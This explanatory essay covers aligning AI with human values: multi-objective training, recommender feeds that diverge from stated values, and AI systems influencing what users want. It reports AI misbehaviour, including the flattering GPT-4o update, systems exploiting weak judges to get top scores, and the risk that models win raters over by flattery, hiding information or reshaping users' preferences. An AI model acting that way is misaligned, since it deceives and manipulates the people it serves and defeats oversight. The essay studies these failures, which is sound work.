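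So the dispute is partly about whether such a judge stays reliable when developers train another system to satisfy it. A judge that agrees with people on ordinary cases can still be a poor training target. If one bad plan in a thousand gets a top score by mistake, a system that submits a single bad plan will almost never benefit, but a system that tries a thousand has a 63% chance of finding at least one that gets a top score. The simulated robot hand that only appeared to hold an object exploited the same kind of weakness in human judges.

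Kim and colleagues provide some evidence on how good these judges are. They asked several language models to rate how strongly texts supported or opposed each of Schwartz's values, from −10 to 10. For 48% of texts, the models disagreed on whether the rating should be positive or negative. Many of those texts may have been close to neutral, and the average rating had the same sign as human labels 82.5% of the time. Still, the disagreement suggests models are better at recognising clear cases than at measuring how much a value is at stake.

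A model can learn from millions of documents that people care about both sleep and work, but it can't learn the grant applicant's *w* from that general knowledge. Barnett's argument is most persuasive for values that nearly everyone shares and outcomes that nearly everyone would call bad. It is less persuasive when an assistant has to choose between two acceptable plans.

### One model, several values

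When developers train a model to act on several values, training for one can make it worse at acting on another. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, tried to limit this effect by giving each objective its own part of the model.

A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, and its final layer, the "head", turns those numbers into a score for every possible next word. Shen and colleagues kept one shared model but gave it several heads. In their experiment on human values, one head was for helpfulness, one for honesty (admitting uncertainty) and one for truthfulness (getting facts right). They trained each head on its own pairs of answers by direct preference optimisation, which minimises

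$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_i(y^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w)} - \log\frac{\pi_i(y^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y^w$ is the preferred answer and $y^l$ the other one, $\pi_i$ is the probability of an answer under head *i*, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that scales the comparison. Training makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the frozen copy, and the other answer less likely. Training on a pair about honesty changes the honesty head and the shared model but not the helpfulness head.

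To write an answer, the model takes a weighted average of the heads' scores for each possible next word. Suppose it is telling the applicant about her chances and has to continue "The panel …". The helpfulness head scores "will" at 2 and "may" at 0, and the honesty head scores "will" at 0 and "may" at 4. With equal weights, "will" gets 1 and "may" gets 2, which gives "may" a probability of 73%. A user can change the weights without retraining the model. If she raises helpfulness to 0.8 and lowers honesty to 0.2, "will" gets 1.6 and "may" gets 0.8, which gives "will" a probability of 69%.

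This is still a weighted sum, but it adds scores for words rather than values for whole outcomes. Averaging the scores has the same effect as multiplying the heads' probabilities, each raised to the power of that head's weight. A head that gives a word a tiny probability can therefore nearly rule it out.

Shen and colleagues compared several methods on the same base model. They measured each value with a reward model, so higher scores mean more of that value according to the reward model:

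| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| Reinforcement learning on an equal-weight sum of three rewards | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 |
| Weighted preference training with one head | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 |
| Merging three separately trained models | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.215 |
| Separate heads, equally weighted | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |

Reinforcement learning on the summed reward produced the most helpful model but reduced honesty slightly and truthfulness by more. Using separate heads improved helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness.

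Weighted preference training also combines the objectives in a single head, yet it improved all three values, so the table doesn't show that adding rewards together caused the damage. The three scores sum to 1.11 for reinforcement learning and 1.26 for separate heads, so even someone who cared only about the equal-weight sum would choose separate heads. Reinforcement learning seems to have maximised the total poorly, although Shen and colleagues put the rewards on a common scale before adding them, which could change this comparison. They also changed the learning method along with the number of heads, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the heads.

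The measurements are another weak point. Shen and colleagues asked people to check one of their automatic judges, which rated whether explanations of maths problems were engaging. The majority of three human raters agreed with it on 77% of outputs. The raters differed in how many of the base model's explanations they called engaging, from 39% to 80%. Shen and colleagues report no similar human check of the honesty and truthfulness scores.

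Some conflicts remained when a reward model guided the writing. At each step, the language model proposed five continuations and the reward model picked one. In conversations with students learning to program, picking for accuracy raised the accuracy score from 0.64 to 0.71 but lowered engagement from 0.34 to 0.27. Picking for engagement raised engagement to 0.47 and accuracy only slightly, to 0.65. A developer still has to decide how much engagement to give up for the extra accuracy.

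Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, train a separate copy of the model for each value and record how training changes its internal settings. Because the changes for one value can undo the effects of another, they add a penalty during training that makes each new set of changes statistically independent of the earlier ones. They then add a weighted sum of the changes to the original model, try many combinations of weights, and keep the models on the Pareto front.

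This can remove conflicts that training created by accident, but not conflicts between the values themselves. If a user asks for instructions that would hurt somebody, making the answer more helpful also makes it more harmful, however the developer arranges the model's internal settings.

### Learning what a group values

All these methods start with a list of values and leave a developer or user to set the weights. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) try to learn the weights from people, along with what each value means in practice.

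Their method avoids part of the identifiability problem by using more than one question about each pair of options. In a driving task, for instance, each person says which of two trips was safer, which was more comfortable, which got closer to the destination, and which she prefers overall. From the answers about each value, the method learns a single measure of that value, assumed to be the same for everyone. From the overall preferences, it learns how much weight people give each measure, much as the applicant's choices between plans narrow the range for *w*.

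The method divides people into groups and learns one set of weights for each group, rather than for each person. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers, then adjusts the weights and the shared measures to fit the new groups. It repeats these steps while training an AI agent to behave as each group would want. It also keeps asking people about the behaviour the agent is learning, because answers about other behaviour may not show how to judge it.

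Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method only on simulated people. One test used 15 simulated firefighters with five different weightings of professionalism against saving lives at all costs. The method usually sorted them into four groups. The groups' weights reproduced about 97% of individual preferences on comparisons not used in training. The other test used 28 simulated car users with 14 different weightings of achievement, safety and comfort. The method sorted them into four to six groups and reproduced 91% of preferences. It was worst at learning what comfort meant, matching the users' judgments on only 75% of comparisons.

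An existing method without a separate step for learning groups reproduced 92% and 89% of preferences in the two tests, so the improvement over it was modest in the second test. The learned behaviour was less exact than the learned preferences. In the firefighter test, fewer than half of the groups' policies were exactly on the true Pareto front, though most were close.

The simulated people were also much easier to learn from than real ones. They all meant the same thing by "safety" and each had exact weights, whereas real people might mean different things by "being a good parent" and have no exact weights to find. The researchers also chose only weightings whose best policies a weighted sum can select, so nobody in the simulation resembled the mother who prefers to split each weekend day. Each simulated firefighter supplied 300 answers before the further questions began, which is a lot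 to ask of a person. An earlier version of the method used real data, but for single decisions rather than behaviour over time. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that future versions should let weights depend on context.

### Separate needs and setpoints

In 2023, Zack Dulberg and colleagues compared two designs for a simulated agent that had to keep several bodily needs near their setpoints by moving around and finding resources. In one design, a single learner tried to improve an overall score. In the other, each need had its own learner, which estimated how much each move would help that need, and the agent took the move with the highest combined estimate.

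The agent with separate learners coped better when the environment changed and when the researchers gave it more needs. It also explored more of its surroundings without anyone programming it to try random moves. As a need grew more urgent, its learner began to dominate the total and sent the agent to places it would otherwise have ignored. This fits Heylighen's view that conflict between drives can be useful. But the researchers had supplied the setpoints, and supplying one for a need such as friendship is much harder.

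Language models learn about setpoints from text and can explain that a person needs enough food but not as much as possible. In 2025, Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested whether models act on this knowledge, using simple simulations in which a model had to keep one or more quantities near a target over many steps. The models often started well, and in some runs they succeeded to the end. In others, they later began increasing a quantity without limit or concentrating on one objective and neglecting the rest, and they seldom recovered.

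The early successes suggest that the models had understood the task, so their later failures are a small but clear example of the gap between knowing a goal and acting on it. A short test would have missed these failures. But the simulations were very simple, and developers have since replaced the models, so someone would need to repeat the test on current ones. An assistant that manages the mother's calendar for a year faces a similar task, because time with her son also has a setpoint.

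### Making models choose between values

Most requests don't force a choice between values. In the data Shen and colleagues used, helpfulness and honesty scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the two values favoured different answers in only 24% of cases. So testing a model on ordinary requests may not reveal much about which value it puts first.

One conflict came from a question about what Real Madrid's president thought of Ronaldo's contract. The helpfulness head's answer included speculation about Ronaldo's future, which made it seem more informative. The honesty head's answer used only information from the supplied passage.

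To study such conflicts, Shen and colleagues collected 7,500 pairs in which one answer was more helpful and the other more honest. The more helpful answer was labelled as better in some pairs, and the more honest one in others. On this data, a model with a single head scored 0.34 for helpfulness and 0.07 for honesty, well below the base model on both. A model with separate, equally weighted heads scored 0.61 and 0.35. Keeping the objectives separate seems to matter most when the labels contradict each other.

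But switching between the heads changed the scores surprisingly little. The helpfulness head scored 0.620 for helpfulness and 0.350 for honesty, and the honesty head scored 0.605 and 0.360. The heads prevented damage during training, but moving all the weight from one to the other gave the user little control over the trade-off between helpfulness and honesty.

The results of testing a model's priorities also depend on how the researcher asks. When Kim and colleagues reworded their instructions, the models' ratings of the same text changed by an average of 3.6 points on the scale from −10 to 10. Asking the models to compare two texts gave steadier results. The researchers assumed that the rankings followed the Boltzmann formula, and gave each text the score for strength of value that best fitted many comparisons. Rewording changed these scores by an average of 2.3 points, and the share of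 texts on which models disagreed about whether the score was positive or negative fell from 48% to 29%. The comparisons also matched human rankings more often than the direct ratings did (84% against 77%).

So the form of a question affects language models as well as people. But Kim and colleagues tested how models judge other texts, and a model that consistently recognises health as a value in a text might still give it little weight in its own advice. When they also instructed models to express several values at chosen strengths, the strongest value tended to dominate the others.

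A better test would describe the applicant's dilemma in many wordings, with the two plans in either order, and record which plan the assistant recommends. It would also give the assistant her draft at eleven at night, without asking about values, and record whether it mentions sleep. If the assistant always recommends the eight-page plan but helps with all ten pages without mentioning the time, its stated ranking is consistent, but the developer can learn little from it about how the assistant will treat the applicant.

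## Deployed systems: what happens when choices stand in for values

Companies inferred what people want from their behaviour long before releasing chatbots. A recommender system, such as the software that orders a social media feed, predicts which items each user will engage with and puts those first. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether the user would reply or spend at least two minutes on the post. If engagement were a good guide to what people value, the feed would show them roughly what they would choose for themselves.

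### What people click and what they ask for

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users read both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The latest tweets show what users would get based only on whom they chose to follow.

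| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the latest tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

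Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the site longer, so it succeeded when judged by behaviour. But it was barely better than showing the latest tweets at giving users what they said they wanted, and for political tweets it was worse.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty collected, that the user had most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A platform that ranked posts this way might make its users happier but also shield them from disagreement.

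When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, users saw much less hostility without seeing more tweets from their own side. To do this, the researchers had to decide for themselves that hostility was bad.

The study had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so the pool may have included few civil tweets from the other side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study is stronger evidence that engagement and stated preferences differ than of how a whole platform would look if it followed stated preferences.

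### Replies to posts that people dislike

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared X's feed with users' values directly. They collected the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label which of Schwartz's nineteen values each post expressed. They then compared each user's own ranking of the values with how common the values were in posts from followed accounts, how much the algorithm promoted them, and which ones the user engaged with. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are in the same order, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

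| Compared with the user's own ranking of values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| Values the algorithm promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that matched their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that did not. When the researchers repeated the study, they again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

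Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly to blame. People often reply to posts to argue with them, and code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but if all the rest had been likes, they would still have carried about two-thirds of the total weight. A user who likes ten posts about kindness and argues with one that disgusts her could therefore see more posts that disgust her.

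This explanation is plausible but untested. The engagement data include only 961 events from 149 people, and the researchers did not change the weight on replies to see what happened. The negative correlation could also reflect values that most users share, rather than each user's particular values. Most people rank benevolence near the top, and the algorithm demoted posts about caring and dependability, so its ranking would conflict with almost anyone's values.

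Users underestimated the mismatch. Their impressions of what the algorithm promoted correlated slightly positively with their values, so a company that asked them whether the feed suited their values would probably have missed the problem. A values questionnaire can reveal it because the answers are separate from the clicks that trained the feed.

### Feeds built on other evidence

Some researchers have tried replacing or supplementing clicks. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) built feeds from interviews in which users described what they wanted. Participants preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and the ordinary one 29%. Other participants specified their feeds through a structured manual procedure and were almost evenly split (33% to 28%; the rest had no preference). Interviews may draw out things that a form misses, but the researchers compared each group's new feeds only with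 its ordinary ones, not with the other group's feeds.

The experiment in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reorders posts from a user's own X feed, using weights from a survey of the user's values. This avoids learning from arguments and idle clicks, but it treats importance ratings as measures of how much of one value a user would give up for another, which the ratings don't measure.

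A third approach leaves individual values aside. Northwestern University (2026) describes a trial of a feed that demoted the most prolific posters and posts likely to be toxic, and favoured posts likely to lead to constructive conversation. Over two months and about 20 million posts, the feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. The designers needed to know only that few people want to be abused, not how each person ranks their values. This cruder knowledge is close to what seems sufficient for avoiding clear harms.

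### An assistant that learned to flatter

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's Model Spec, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

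A small change in the weights of a weighted sum can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 3 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 6 points above the candid one. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores 1.2 points higher overall. At 30% its lead is 0.3 points, and at 40% the flattering answer leads by 0.6. A developer who tested only the first two weights would see the model choose the candid answer both times.

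OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, but none of those used to approve a release measured flattery. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. The company judged that trial by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which were much the same kind of evidence as the new training signal. Some expert testers gave the best warning when they said the model felt slightly off, although nobody had specifically asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

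*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". If the assistant tells the grant applicant that her draft is brilliant, she may give the response a thumbs-up that night, and the rating stays the same when the funder rejects her three months later.

This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't show how much each change contributed. But it does reveal a gap between writing a priority down and getting a model to follow it, since the Model Spec already discouraged flattery. A rule can have lexicographic priority in a written spec and still be outweighed by users' approval if training treats it as one signal among several. Anthropic faces a similar gap between the balance its constitution prescribes and the answers Claude gives. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before releases and to let problems with a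 model's behaviour block a launch, even when the user trials look good.

More personalized settings would only partly help. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* pointed out that one default personality cannot suit all 500 million weekly users. But a user who enjoys flattery might well choose a flattering assistant, and the company would still have to decide whether to offer one.

### When the system changes what people think

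So far, the system has misread people's values, which could have stayed the same throughout. It can also change those values. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The study had 4,965 participants, according to Nature Asia. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more with the site, and their political opinions became more conservative.

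Opinions shifted most on political priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that early exposure to the algorithm has a lasting effect on people's attitudes and which accounts they follow, though they detected no effect on partisanship.

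This may explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found no political effect when researchers switched the algorithm off. If the algorithm has already led someone to follow new accounts, she will keep seeing their posts in a chronological feed. A developer who tests for influence by turning a system off could therefore miss influence that has already happened.

The experiment measured political opinions, which can shift without any change in broader values such as security or fairness. The size of the effect on X is also a poor guide to how much an assistant would change its users' views, because X's algorithm only chooses among other people's posts, while an assistant writes its own replies and can answer users' objections.

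### Whose preferences should count

If a system can change what people want, it may be able to score well by making them easier to please. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent this by giving a person a cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions and determines how she judges each action:

$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad \text{reward} = R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

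Here *s* is the state of the world, *a* is the system's action, and *T* gives the probabilities of what happens next. Each action can change the person as well as the world, so the reward for an action depends on which version of the person judges it. The formula does not specify which version to use.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he is now would rate being shown them at −100. If the system shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates them at +100 from then on. If the system stops, he goes back to his old self. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 and that the system plans for ten days. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts:

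| Whose judgement counts | Total for showing conspiracies every day | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is on each day | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | Shows them |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | Shows them |
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | Nothing |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | −1,000 | Nothing |
| Bob today, ignoring all later days | −100 | Nothing |
| Bob on each day, with a ban on influencing him | Not allowed | Nothing |
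| Every possible Bob, each of whom must be at least as well off as if the system did nothing | Not allowed, since the original Bob objects | Nothing |
| The version of Bob that the developer trusts | −1,000 or 1,000 | Depends on the developer |

Most people would say that the first two rules fail here. But suppose the system instead invites Bob to go running, which he hates at first and then comes to love. If the numbers are the same, every rule makes the same decision as before, so the first two get him running and the next five leave him on the sofa. The last rule can get both cases right, but only if the developer already knows whether to trust Bob's preferences before or after they change. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that changing the story can make the same influence seem desirable, so the mathematics alone may not determine the right answer.

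Some of the cautious rules can also do harm. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, a system that serves those preferences will keep him one. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet. An assistant that serves this original ambition will push him into a poet's life, even though he will hate it once he has it.

Current training methods roughly correspond to some of these rules. A recommender that maximises total engagement resembles the first, because it judges each click by the user's preferences at that moment. Standard RLHF resembles the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2024 that such training could lead a model to win raters over by flattering them or hiding information.

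Making a system plan less far ahead can remove its incentive to change users. Suppose a user would give a system 5 points a day as she is and 6 points a day if it changed her, and that the system would lose 100 points once by changing her. The change raises the system's total only if it plans more than 100 days ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where the change is permanent. But short planning creates other problems. Clickbait gets a click today and makes the user trust the site less later, and a system that optimizes only for the next click ignores that loss.

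Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that helping people is hopeless. People help friends whose wishes change, usually in ways the friends find acceptable, without a theory of which wishes count. An AI assistant might also do this in ordinary cases, but unlike a friend, it can learn from millions of conversations which remarks make people easier to please.

### Putting limits on the change

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, who wrote *Constructive Alignment*, would let AI systems influence people's preferences but put limits on how. A system would try to improve a person's wellbeing, as best it could estimate it, under five constraints:

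- It should not set her short-term wants, goals, identity and values against each other.
- Looking back, she should endorse what happened.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less certain it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The limit on movement compares the person with how she would have developed under some baseline, such as no assistant or, for a pupil, a human tutor:

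$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}, \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B$$

Here π is the system's policy, π₀ is the baseline, and *d* measures the distance between the person's average preferences under each. The limit δ_max applies to this distance at any one time, and the limit *B* applies to its total over the whole period.

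Averaging leaves a loophole. If an assistant is equally likely to turn the applicant into someone who lives for her work or someone who neglects it, the two changes could cancel out in the average, and the assistant would pass with a gap of zero. Measuring the gap for each possible course of events before averaging would close the loophole. This would still require the assistant to estimate how she would have developed without the assistant, which nobody can observe.

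The bigger weakness is that Kanwal and Tran judge which changes a person would endorse by her preferences at the end of the period, which the system has helped to form. Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of how he had changed. The requirement of accurate beliefs might protect him, because conspiracy theories make factual claims. It wouldn't protect the applicant if a year of encouragement from her assistant made her care more about her career and less about her health without giving her any false beliefs.

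A tight limit on movement would protect her better, but it would also block good changes. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is a poor standard for someone whose preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because that person may need help to change. They don't specify how tight the limits should be, and say alignment remains underdetermined until somebody decides which changes count as improvements.

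A developer could ask the applicant in January which changes in herself she would welcome, and ask her in December whether she is glad about the changes that happened. If both answers favour the change, the assistant has reasonable grounds to continue. If she said in January that she never wanted to become someone who works every weekend, but says in December that she is glad she has become one, the five constraints don't determine which answer should count.
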